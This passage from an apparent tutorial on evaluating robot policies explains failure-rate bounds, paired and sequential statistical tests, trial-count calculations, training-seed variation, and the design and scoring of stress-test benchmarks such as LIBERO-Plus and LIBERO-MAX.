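Evaluators also need a rule for trials that don't end clearly. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 runs, of which 80 reach the customer, 8 end in a collision or at a wrong address, and 12 run out of time. Its failure rate is 8% if time-outs don't count as failures, 9% if the evaluator discards them, and 20% if they count as failures. If a remote operator rescues the robot in 5 of the 80 completed runs, counting those runs as failures too raises the rate to 25%. For most purposes 25% is the fairest figure, since the robot completed only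 75 runs on time and by itself.

The results should also include the number of rescues, though a low number is not always good. Gao and colleagues note that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or prevent it from finishing its task. A written rule for when operators must step in makes the counts comparable.

The rules in *HolidayFactory 1.0* are unusually precise. A job can end as completed, failed, timed out or unfinished, and if a failure and a completion occur in the same step, the job counts as failed. A condition such as "upright on the belt" must hold for a set number of steps, so that a brief contact doesn't trigger it. The developers tested the rules for six of the seven tasks on 32 scripted robot movements with known outcomes, along with other checks. They found and corrected an error that registered new jobs while the robot was still carrying an object. Evaluators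 who score trials by hand could check their scoring by having two people score the same recordings and comparing the results.

A single failure rate also gives a late parcel the same weight as an injured pedestrian. A severity scale for the delivery robot might have four levels: a delay the robot recovers from, a job that needs human help, damage to property, and injury. The evaluator can then calculate a separate bound for each level. The retrained robot's 30 failures in 200 runs give a Wilson interval of 11% to 21% for failures of any kind. If none of them injured anyone, the upper bound on the injury rate is still 1.5% per run, which would be unacceptable on a public pavement.

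Differences in severity can also distort comparisons with people. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's cars were in 11 crashes over 1.3 million miles, but seven were too minor to require a report to the authorities. Counting all 11 gives about 850 crashes per 100 million miles, and counting only the four reportable ones gives about 310. Only the second figure is comparable with the human rate of 190 reported crashes. Because that figure is based on four crashes, its 95% interval runs from about 84 to 790. This range includes the human rate, so the data could not show whether the cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

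### Conditions outside the sample

Every bound in this section applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose the delivery robot completes 300 runs without a failure in a city where glare affects 2% of runs. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 1%. But only about six of those runs took place in glare, and six runs without a failure give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate in glare. The 1% bound therefore would not apply in a city with more glare.

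More trials in the original conditions would not solve this problem. The T-shirt policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials there, which gives a Wilson interval of 43% to 82%, but it failed eight times in a row in the reorganised lab, which gives an upper bound of 31% on its success rate in the new layout. Running 2,000 trials in the old layout would have made the first estimate more precise, but it would still have applied only to that layout.

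Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, 2024) developed a method that uses as few trials as possible to calculate a lower bound on a robot's performance in a given environment, at a confidence level the user chooses. They measured how well a policy on a real robot generalised by testing it in new environments instead of extrapolating from the old one.

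Testing each condition separately multiplies the number of trials. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of dry weather, rain, fog, glare and darkness, the delivery robot would need 299 runs without a failure in each condition, or 1,495 in all.

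## How can two methods be compared fairly?

Suppose one policy succeeds in 12 of 20 trials (60%) and another in 14 of 20 (70%). The difference looks like a useful improvement.

Fisher's exact test is a simple way to check whether chance could explain the gap between 12 and 14 successes. It keeps the totals of 26 successes and 14 failures fixed and calculates how likely each split between the two policies would be if the outcomes were assigned at random. An even split of 13 successes each would happen 26% of the time. Every other split is at least as uneven as 12 and 14, so if the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear 74% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −19 to +39 percentage points, so the second policy could be much better than the first or much worse.

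A difference in success rates is stronger evidence when it comes from more trials. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for flipping and serving a pancake. One succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and the other in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming that every success rate was equally likely beforehand, they estimated an 11% chance that the policy with the lower success rate was actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same success rates, that chance would be close to zero.

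### How many trials a difference needs

Suppose two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70%, and an evaluator runs n trials of each. If both policies instead had the average rate of 65%, the observed gap would vary around zero with a standard error of √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35/n), or 0.675/√n. The observed gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors.

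With true rates of 60% and 70%, the observed gap varies around 0.10 with a standard error of √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n), or 0.671/√n. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, 0.10 must lie 0.84 of these standard errors above it. This gives

0.10 = (1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671)/√n

so √n is about 18.87 and n is 356. The evaluator needs 356 trials of each policy, or 712 altogether. With 20 trials of each, the chance of detecting the difference is about 10% at best.

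Abuelsamen needs 93 trials to measure a single success rate to within 10 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point gap between two methods takes about four times as many trials per method. The measured gap combines the errors of two estimates, which doubles the number needed. If the true gap equalled the margin of error, the test would miss it half the time, so reaching 80% power roughly doubles the number again.

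| True success rates | Trials of each policy for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

For the delivery robot whose failure rate in glare falls from 30% to 15%, the same calculation gives 121 runs of each version.

### Running the trials

Running many trials doesn't make a comparison fair if the two policies face different conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example report of a careful comparison, in which two policies each had 20 attempts to pick up an energy bar and put it on a wooden tray.

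Before testing, the researchers wrote down that a trial would count as a success if the bar ended up on the tray with the tray on the table, even if the robot hit other objects. They recommend that the person who designed the task write the success criteria and someone else apply them, because a second person is more likely to notice cases the wording doesn't cover.

Both policies should then start from the same states. The researchers chose ten arrangements of the objects and ran each policy twice from each, using an image overlay to put everything back in the same place. Small differences in layout can matter more than the choice of policy. Arkhangelskiy (2026) compared two layouts in *PhAIL*, a benchmark in which a real robot arm moves items between bins. The camera and the destination bin were on the same side in one layout and on opposite sides in the other. A policy called GR00T completed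 57.8% of the work in the same-side layout and 35.6% in the other, while a second policy, π0.5, completed 51.1% and 45.0%. Testing GR00T only in the same-side layout and π0.5 only in the other would have put GR00T almost 13 points ahead, while swapping the layouts would have put π0.5 more than 15 points ahead.

The evaluator should also alternate between the policies within each session and choose at random which goes first. If one policy ran all morning and the other all afternoon, a change in daylight or a worn gripper could look like a difference between the policies. In the energy-bar test, each policy had 12 trials on the first day and 8 more four days later, so any change between the days affected both. If the T-shirt researchers had tested one policy before reorganising their lab and the other afterwards, they could have mistaken the new layout's effect for a difference between policies.

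The evaluator should not know which policy is running, because the same person often places the objects, decides when to stop the robot and judges borderline results. In *PhAIL*, software picked the next policy at random and the operator could intervene only to trigger a safety stop. Blinding is harder when people score recordings, since policies often have recognisable ways of moving. A single unblinded reviewer checked the *PhAIL* recordings that needed manual review.

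The first energy-bar policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the second in 14 of 20, which gives no reason to prefer either, but they failed in different ways. In six of its seven failures, the first policy didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. In all six of its failures, the second policy picked up the bar, then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Developers would probably need different fixes for the two policies.

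Comparing more policies raises the chance of a false positive. Four policies make six pairs, and if all four were equally good, six independent tests at the 5% level would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.8%. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one then takes about 550 trials of each policy instead of 356. Evaluators need this correction if they will report any significant result, but not if they will claim only that a policy is better on all three of three tasks, because all three tests must then be significant.

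### Paired trials and McNemar's test

When two policies run from the same starting states, the evaluator can compare their outcomes pair by pair. A pair in which both succeed or both fail gives no information about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. If the policies were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeds in a discordant pair. The exact p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses, one for each discordant pair, would split at least as unevenly as the observed results.

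If two policies succeed in 12 and 14 of 20 matched trials, between two and fourteen of the pairs are discordant, meaning that only one policy succeeds. With two discordant pairs, the second policy wins both and the p-value is 0.50. With fourteen, it wins 8 to 6 and the p-value is 0.79, so pairing cannot make this result significant. Reaching the 5% level takes at least six discordant pairs, and with exactly six, the same policy must win them all.

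Pairing is more useful when the policies usually succeed and fail on the same tasks. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared a modified policy with the official π0.5 on 10,030 tasks in LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies conditions such as camera position, lighting and layout. Both policies succeeded on 7,986 tasks and both failed on 899. The modified policy alone succeeded on 661, and π0.5 alone on 484. Their success rates differed by only 1.8 percentage points, but McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.0000002, compared with about 0.0004 for an unpaired test on the same totals. Without pairing, the same precision would have required about 2.2 times as many trials. However, McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so its p-value is too small if many of the tasks are close variations on one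 another.

The number of pairs needed depends on d, the share that are discordant, and Δ, the difference in success rates:

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²)]²/Δ²

If the outcomes of two policies with success rates of 60% and 70% were unrelated, 46% of pairs would be discordant, meaning that one policy succeeds and the other fails. The evaluator would then need about 359 pairs, so pairing would save nothing. If only 20% of pairs were discordant, 155 pairs would be enough.

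For a 5-point difference, the formula gives about 310 pairs if 10% are discordant and about 780 if 25% are. Arkhangelskiy uses the same formula but reports 600 to 1,500 paired trials, roughly twice as many. Those figures would be about right if each pair were counted as two trials, one per policy.

Discordant pairs can also show which conditions an improvement comes from. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a training method with two underlying models, Ovis-U1 and Wan, on 1,506 shared LIBERO-Plus tasks. Under camera changes, the Ovis-U1 version won 71 discordant pairs and lost 9 against its baseline. The Wan version won 31 and lost 28, which is no evidence of improvement. The Wan version improved most clearly when testers changed the robot's starting state, winning 45 pairs and losing 10.

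Matching helps less when a policy's own behaviour varies, and many policies choose actions partly at random. In simulation, *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that this randomness could change average success rates by around 2–3% even with the same scenes and checkpoint. On a real robot arm, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that one checkpoint succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, then in only 2 of 10 six days later. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, and this was one of twelve retests, so the drop doesn't prove that conditions had changed.

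### Stopping early

With an ordinary significance test, deciding when to stop based on the results so far makes false positives more common and confidence intervals less reliable. This applies both to stopping after 15 trials because one method has a clear lead and to running a few more after 50 because the result is nearly significant. Testing at ten equally spaced points, each time at the 5% level, raises the false-positive rate to about 19%.

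Sequential tests let evaluators check results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single check would need. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies on trials that either succeed or fail. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 5%. STEP spreads that 5% evenly over the planned trials. For each point in the experiment, it calculates which combinations of success counts are lopsided enough to justify stopping without exceeding the total false-positive risk allowed so far. This calculation covers every success rate that the two policies might share.

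In one experiment, one checkpoint folded a towel successfully in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 trials of each. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, it would have needed 23, so a high maximum adds few trials when the gap is large.

Snyder and colleagues also used STEP to test a single policy under distribution shift. The policy cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug, but in 28% with a towel and mug that looked different. STEP needed between 8 and 13 trials in each condition to detect the drop, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed.

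STEP could not confirm two small differences in success rate. A policy that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68 of 100 trials in the original conditions, but in 59 of 100 when other objects were more often present on the counter. Another policy succeeded in 76 of 100 trials in the original conditions. The researchers estimated that a confident decision would require up to about 500 trials per policy or condition.

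Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 of the planned 1,500 trials per policy, 32% fewer than the slowest of the other sequential tests. The reduction relative to a fixed plan depends on the plan's size. It also varied by task, with one taking 36 of its planned 500 trials and another taking 225.

### Graded scores

Partial credit can also reduce the number of trials needed, because it distinguishes a robot that completes five of six steps from one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a sequential test for scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

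N-SCORE keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the total by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − baseline's score)

where ξ is a number from 0 to 1 chosen using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the total doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and declare an improvement at the 5% level. With ξ at 0.5, a pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 multiplies the total by 1.2, and 17 such pairs in a row would be enough.

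This guarantee limits how often a policy is declared better when it is not. It does not mean that 95% of declared improvements are real, because that share also depends on how many of the tested changes work. The paper's formal theorem states the guarantee in the second sense, but the paper's method supports only the first.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to existing results from a large Toyota Research Institute study. In simulation, the fixed plan used 2,000 trials. STEP needed 1,280 using only success or failure, and N-SCORE needed 598 using partial credit for completed steps, 70% fewer than the fixed plan. On real robots, the original plan had 500 trials, STEP used 376, and N-SCORE used 286, about 43% fewer than planned. An older sequential method used only 260 with the same partial-credit scores, so most of the improvement over STEP came from the scores and not from N-SCORE itself.

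A policy can also improve its partial-credit score without completing more tasks. In the pancake experiment, a third policy flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but completed the whole task in only 4. Evaluators should choose which score to use before testing, and they should still test success rates before claiming that one policy has a higher success rate.

### Comparing completion times

Arkhangelskiy argues that studies commonly run far fewer trials than the numbers calculated above. In a survey of 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on real robots, the typical number of trials per condition was 10 to 20. None of the papers reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

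*PhAIL* uses completion times to get more information from each trial. One robot arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between two bins. Arkhangelskiy trained four policies on the same 449 demonstrations and collected 995 episodes. In 396 of these episodes, a person operated the same arm remotely. Arkhangelskiy works for the company that makes the software behind the benchmark, but the recordings are public, so others can check the scoring.

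For every policy and object, he plotted the share of items placed within each length of time. The curve's height at 30 seconds is the success rate with a 30-second limit. He counted an item that the robot lost outside the bins as taking infinitely long, which keeps the curve below 100%. If time ran out while the robot was still working, he recorded only that the item would have taken longer than the time allowed.

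For each of the four objects, the main test measures the largest vertical gap between the two policies' curves, then averages the four gaps. It uses a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole episodes to check whether chance could explain the result.

With roughly 35 episodes per policy and object, Arkhangelskiy could distinguish five of the six pairs of policies. SmolVLA was clearly worse than the other three, and ACT differed from both GR00T and π0.5 after a Bonferroni correction. Neither test run on the full data distinguished GR00T from π0.5.

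The ranking of the three better policies depended on the summary score.

| Score | π0.5 | GR00T | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items placed within 30 seconds | 47% | 51% | 44% |
| Average time per item, capped at 240 seconds | 77.7 s | 77.2 s | 100.9 s |
| Speed relative to the human, averaged over objects | 13.8% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Chance of placing an item faster than the human | 10.0% | 9.5% | 13.4% |

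GR00T leads on the first two scores, π0.5 on the third and ACT on the fourth. The differences between GR00T and π0.5 are well within the margin of error, but ACT changed position because it placed more items very quickly, then fell behind over longer periods. The human averaged 10.5 seconds per item, so a policy's chance of beating the human depends almost entirely on its fastest placements, whereas a warehouse operator would probably care more about average time.

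Arkhangelskiy also estimated how many episodes each test would need by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the data. The curve-based test reached 80% power with 25 episodes per object for GR00T against ACT and 30 for π0.5 against ACT. Tests of success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not reach 80% power for any close pair with up to 30 episodes. This is good evidence that completion times help, but the estimates may be optimistic because resampling treats the observed differences between methods as the true ones. The paper's claim that the method is about 30 times more efficient than McNemar's test also relies on the figure of 600 to 1,500 trials. The formula's results would put the ratio nearer 15.

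### Comparing training methods

All of these tests compare checkpoints, but showing that one training method is better than another requires several training runs of each. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Each policy was tested ten times, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of those trials, respectively. The policies' prediction errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%, so checking prediction error alone would not have revealed the problem.

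Which random seed performs better can also depend on the amount of training data. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, one seed of a method called Diffusion Policy succeeded in 6 of 10 trials after training on 100 demonstrations, while another succeeded in none. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and the second in 7. When the second was retested, it succeeded in only 2.

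Other methods are more consistent. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained simulated robots with four image encoders, the parts of a policy that process camera images, using three seeds for each. The encoders ranked in the same order with every seed. But the leading encoder's worst run scored 28.22% and the runner-up's best run scored 28.44%, so comparing only those two runs would have reversed the top two places.

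Suppose the true success rates of each method's training runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one run per method, the difference between methods has a standard error of about 14 points, however many trials the evaluator performs. Reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take about 16 training runs of each method. If the standard deviation were 2 points, variation between runs would matter much less.

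For a fixed number of trials, testing several runs briefly is usually better than testing one run thoroughly. With the 10-point standard deviation between runs and a success rate near 65%, testing one run 100 times estimates the method's average success rate with a standard error of about 11 points. Testing five runs 20 times each reduces the standard error to 6.5 points.

Readers should also check what a paper means by "three seeds". In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the seeds control the simulator and the policy's random choices while the checkpoint stays the same, so the spread across seeds does not measure variation between training runs.

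Selecting the best checkpoint can also bias a comparison. If ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 70% and a developer tests each one 20 times, the best observed rate will average about 85%. The developer should retest the chosen checkpoint on new trials and select the baseline's checkpoint in the same way. *GenPA* (2026) used the same starting states to select checkpoints and to produce its standard results, but also retested its best checkpoints on separate states.

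The baseline also needs comparable training. In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the modified policy beat the official π0.5 by 1.8 points, but it beat the original design with matched additional training by 3.6 points, apparently because the extra training had made the original design worse. The 3.6-point margin is more relevant to whether the modification helped, while someone choosing which policy to use would care about the 1.8-point margin.

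### Are enough hardware trials affordable?

Larger experiments take a long time because real robots are slow and somebody has to reset the scene after every trial. If a trial and its reset take three minutes, the 712 trials needed to tell 60% from 70% would take about 36 hours, or roughly a working week for one robot. Many labs could spend that long on a paper's main claim, but not on every task and design choice.

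Pairing would cut this to about 16 hours if only 20% of pairs were discordant. Early stopping and graded scores can save more, but evaluators cannot simply multiply the reported savings. STEP, for example, uses only each policy's total number of successes, so it gains nothing from information about which trials were matched. N-SCORE uses the difference within each pair, so it should benefit from matching.

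Large improvements take relatively few trials to confirm with these methods, but small ones can still take hundreds. With 50 unpaired trials of each policy, a lab has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 85%. That many trials is reasonable for detecting large improvements, provided the lab reports smaller gaps as unresolved.

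## How is a controlled stress test built and scored?

In a stress test, an evaluator changes chosen conditions by known amounts and measures how much each change reduces performance. The evaluator has to decide what to change and by how much, and confirm that a capable robot could still do the task. They also have to choose a measure of robustness before seeing any results, because common measures can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

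Most of the examples below use simulated robot arms, because a simulator lets evaluators change one thing precisely and repeat the test thousands of times. The same steps apply to real robots.

### Choosing what to change

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard LIBERO test reuses the training tasks with the objects in slightly different starting positions, so a policy can score well by repeating movements from its training data. They made larger changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Policies that had succeeded in more than 90% of standard trials almost always failed when the objects' positions or the task changed. On one group of tasks with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in 0% of trials and π0.5 in 38%. The results cover only these three policies, so they do not show how newer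 ones would do.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a broader test with 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, covering seven kinds of change. One of the best policies they tested, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of standard trials and 69.6% of the variants. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran the policy ABot-M0 on all 10,030 variants without extra training for them. It succeeded in 96.8% of standard trials and 80.0% of the variants.

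| Kind of change | Example | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | Arm joints start at different angles | 31.9% | 60.8% |
| Camera viewpoint | Camera moves or turns | 56.4% | 65.7% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 74.2% | 79.1% |
| Sensor noise | Blurred images | 75.8% | 90.2% |
| Instruction | Longer or less direct wording | 79.5% | 83.9% |
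| Lighting | Different color, direction or shadows | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | New wall or table texture | 93.3% | 94.1% |

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, also from 2026, reports a slightly higher score of 81.1% for its best policy, but on a subset of 1,506 variants. FastWAM succeeded on only 55.3% of the same subset despite a standard score of 97.0%, so high standard scores are still a poor guide to robustness.

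A small loss in performance can also mean that a policy ignores the input being changed. Rewording the instructions had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT because the policy largely ignored them. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions completely, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they instead named a different object in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to carry out the original task. A stress test therefore needs some changes that should alter the robot's behaviour as well as some that should not.

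### Setting severity levels

Evaluators can test each change at several levels of severity to find where performance starts to fail. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven changes to a robot's hardware setup, including moved cameras, poor calibration between camera and arm, motor commands that are too strong or too weak, a shifted base and worn gripper pads. The tasks stayed the same, each change had five levels, and each of the 210 conditions had 500 trials. The main camera, for example, was moved 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 degrees around the workspace, with a larger change in distance at each level.

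The eight policies that completed the full test averaged 93.2% success with the normal setup. Their average fell to 91.4% at the lowest severity, then to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at each higher level. Testing only at the lowest severity would have made the policies look almost unaffected.

Two changes at the same level are not necessarily equally severe. At level 3, average success was 44.8% with a moved camera and 93.1% with noise in the arm's reported position. This does not show that robots are generally more sensitive to camera position, because there is no reason to treat a 20-degree camera move as equivalent to a 10-millimetre position error. Records of how far cameras move in use would make such comparisons more meaningful.

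Fei and colleagues set levels differently, by running four policies and sorting the variants by how often the policies succeeded on them. This helps find hard cases, but the levels no longer correspond to physical amounts. The sorting also guarantees that those four policies' success declines from level 1 to level 5.

Evaluators can misjudge which changes will be severe. Cui and colleagues predicted that changing how often the robot receives commands would have mild effects, but reducing the rate from 20 to 5 commands per second lowered average success by 78 percentage points. At the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives, so the policies had learned to request large movements. At the slower rate, the arm completes about 64% of each movement and overshoots.

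### Combining changes

Changing one condition at a time shows which change caused a drop in performance. But a robot in use may have a bumped camera and poor light at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with six kinds of change, first separately and then in pairs, using 2,000 trials for each test.

To see whether two changes make each other worse, the evaluator needs a predicted success rate for the two combined. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of nominal trials, 72% with a moved camera and 63% in poor light. The moved camera leaves 80% of the nominal success rate, and poor light leaves 70%. If these effects multiply, the predicted success rate with both changes is 56% of the nominal rate, or 50.4%.

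Fei and colleagues' measure of interaction looks more complicated, but its sign depends only on

s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁

where s₀₀ is success with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are success with one change, and s₁₁ is success with both. The result is negative exactly when the success rate with both changes is below the multiplied prediction. They found consistently negative values, so testing each change separately would have made the policy look more robust to combinations than it was.

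Whether a combination is worse than expected also depends on how the evaluator predicts its result. Subtracting the two losses of 18 and 27 points from 90% gives a prediction of 45%. An observed rate of 48% would be better than that prediction but worse than the one obtained by multiplication.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Eleven changes at five levels each make 55 single conditions but 1,375 pairs. At 500 trials each, the pairs would take 687,500 trials for one policy on one set of tasks. Evaluators can sample combinations or focus on changes that are likely to occur together, such as darkness and rain.

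### Checking that the task is still possible

If a camera no longer shows the target, a failed trial reveals little about the policy. Cui and colleagues checked which objects remained visible by replaying a human demonstration with each changed camera. In about 5% of the camera trials, an object needed for the task never appeared. But when the camera was moved 35 degrees, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of trials on one group of tasks. The necessary objects were visible in every one of those episodes, so missing objects could not explain the low success rate.

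For the calibration error, they replayed demonstrations with commands that cancelled it. These replays succeeded about as often as those with the normal setup, so a controller with information about the fault could still do the task.

A bad solvability check can wrongly rule out a fair condition. When testing different command rates, the researchers first checked solvability by replaying recorded commands without correcting for the arm's actual position. The replays failed even in mild conditions, which suggested that the tasks had become impossible, but a controller that corrected its path at every step completed tasks in many of the same conditions. With the robot's base moved, that controller failed the check for 14 of 40 combinations of task group and direction, but the policies under test solved 13 of those 14.

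One success proves that a task is possible in that trial, but not in every trial in the condition. A failed check does not prove that the task is impossible. Evaluators should set the rules for removing impossible cases before testing; otherwise, they could remove the cases that their preferred method fails.

### Keeping some changes hidden

Developers who know the test conditions can train for them. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 training examples with the same software that produced their test variants. Training OpenVLA-OFT on these examples raised its success rate on the test variants from 67.9% to 79.5%. The training helped with the kinds of change it included, but this result doesn't show whether it would help with others.

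Cui and colleagues examined that question with the checkpoint trained on LIBERO-Plus changes. It beat ordinary OpenVLA-OFT by about 17 points when the main camera turned, about 20 when it moved, and about 5 when the lens changed. On the eight other hardware changes, the two policies were within about 2 points of each other. The checkpoint had no advantage even when the wrist camera changed, which its training had not varied.

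An evaluator should therefore hide entire kinds of change from developers, not only new amounts of familiar ones. If developers train with camera shifts of 5 and 15 degrees, a hidden test at 10 degrees mainly checks whether the policy can handle an intermediate shift. A hidden test with worn gripper pads gives more evidence about how the policy handles changes the developers did not anticipate.

Secrecy makes results harder to check. To reduce this problem, evaluators can publish a checksum of the hidden test files before testing, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. After testing, they can release the files so that others can verify the checksum and repeat the test. Once the files are public, evaluators need new hidden changes for the next round.

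### LIBERO-MAX: changes during a task

Zhang and colleagues designed LIBERO-MAX, released in September 2026, to isolate the effect of one change in the middle of a task. They first run a policy without the change and record its actions. They then restore the starting state and replay those actions until the gripper comes near a chosen object, when they introduce the change and let the policy continue.

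The two runs share every action up to the change, so earlier behaviour cannot explain a difference in their outcomes. If the runs were separate from the start, a policy that chooses actions partly at random might approach the object badly in one of them before the change.

The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, with 1,000 for each of eight changes. The target or its destination can move, the camera can shift, noise can corrupt the images, the lighting or colours can change, and extra objects or an obstacle can appear. Of the 8,000 cases, 5,600 come from LIBERO-Plus and 2,400 from LIBERO-PRO, so many already include an unfamiliar condition at the start. The researchers selected all the cases without looking at any policy's results.

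All fourteen policies did worse with the changes, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Depending on the policy, 20.8% to 56.1% of earlier successes became failures. Moving the target or destination generally did the most damage, lowering results by 21.2 to 52.4 points. Changes to the camera or sensor noise lowered them by 13.3 to 49.7 points, and an obstacle lowered them by only 1.8 to 8.3 points. In one of the more extreme results, Fast-WAM's success rate in the sensor-noise cases fell from 43.4% without the noise to 0.3% with it.

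A separate experiment applied the same camera shift either before or during the task, so the changes compared were the same size.

| Policy | No camera shift | Shift before start | Shift during task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the shift came during the task, probably because they had already completed part of it with the familiar view.

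Robots may fail after mid-task changes because they continue with actions planned before the change. The researchers tested this on 800 pairs by varying how often four of the policies received a new observation. Across 18 settings, the mid-task change still lowered success by 11.1 to 23.0 points. Delayed observations may contribute to this drop, but observing more often did not eliminate it.

Automated checks covered visibility, collisions and whether objects stayed within the workspace, but the human review of whether the tasks remained feasible was incomplete. Some losses may therefore come from impossible tasks, which would make the measured effect too large. Every policy also failed to reach the change in some cases, and keeping those cases in the average makes the measured effect a little smaller.

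### Why the smallest drop can mislead

SmolVLA had the smallest drop in LIBERO-MAX, at 11.0 points, compared with 13.4 points for MolmoAct2. The paired counts show why SmolVLA was not the more robust policy in any useful sense.

| | MolmoAct2 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in both runs | 5,091 | 916 |
| Succeeded only without the change | 1,336 | 1,170 |
| Succeeded only with the change | 264 | 287 |
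| Failed in both runs | 1,309 | 5,627 |
| Success without the change | 80.3% | 26.1% |
| Success with the change | 66.9% | 15.0% |

Without the change, SmolVLA succeeded in only 2,086 of 8,000 runs, so it had few successes to lose. The change turned 1,170 of those successes (56.1%) into failures. MolmoAct2 lost 1,336 of its 6,427 successes (20.8%) and succeeded more than four times as often as SmolVLA after the change.

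The same problem can arise when comparing two settings of one policy. X-VLA's drop was 11.1 points when it took a new observation after every two actions and 21.1 points when it did so after every sixteen. The setting with the smaller drop would have been the wrong choice, because its success rate after a change was 10.8%, compared with 39.2% for the other.

### Measures of robustness

**Success under shift** is the success rate in the changed conditions. The **drop** is nominal success minus success under shift, and the **retained share** is success under shift divided by nominal success. Suppose a baseline succeeds in 80% of nominal trials and 50% under shift, and a new method succeeds in 90% and 58%.

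| Measure | Baseline | New method | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal success | 80% | 90% | New method |
| Success under shift | 50% | 58% | New method |
| Drop | 30 points | 32 points | Baseline |
| Retained share | 62.5% | 64% | New method |
| Rise in failure rate | 2.5 times | 4.2 times | Baseline |

The new method succeeds more often in both conditions, so an operator would normally prefer it. Its success rate drops more because it started higher. The last row compares failure rates, which rise from 20% to 50% for the baseline and from 10% to 42% for the new method. Developers could therefore call either system more robust by choosing the measure after seeing the results. Reporting nominal success and success under shift lets readers calculate every other measure in the table.

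Retained share should be paired with a minimum level of performance, because a robot that succeeds in 2% of trials under both conditions retains 100% of its success but is useless. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) required image classifiers to have a nominal accuracy of at least 75% and a retained share of at least 90%. None of the LIBERO-MAX policies would have met the 90% requirement; MolmoAct2 came closest, with 83.3%.

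**Conditional regression** is the share of nominal successes that become failures under shift. Measuring it requires paired trials, because overall success rates do not show which trials changed. Given only those rates, it could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5% for the baseline in the table above, and from 35.6% to 46.7% for the new method.

Chance can also turn a success into a failure. In the camera experiment, HiMem-WAM failed in 66 of the 725 cases where it had succeeded without the mid-task camera shift, a conditional regression of 9.1%. But it succeeded in 67 cases where it had failed without the shift, so its overall success rate barely changed. Small differences after the shift, rather than a harder view, may have caused some of the 66 failures. Evaluators can estimate this effect by running the unchanged condition twice with different random choices and counting how many successes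 become failures.

The **worst-condition score** is the lowest success rate in any tested condition. In LIBERO-RIG, Cosmos Policy had the second-highest average success rate across the eleven hardware changes, at 80.8%, but succeeded in only 41.9% of trials when the command rate changed. Ranking the eight fully tested policies by their lowest success rate under any hardware change would move it from second to fifth. This measure suits operators who cannot avoid the worst condition or who would face serious harm in it.

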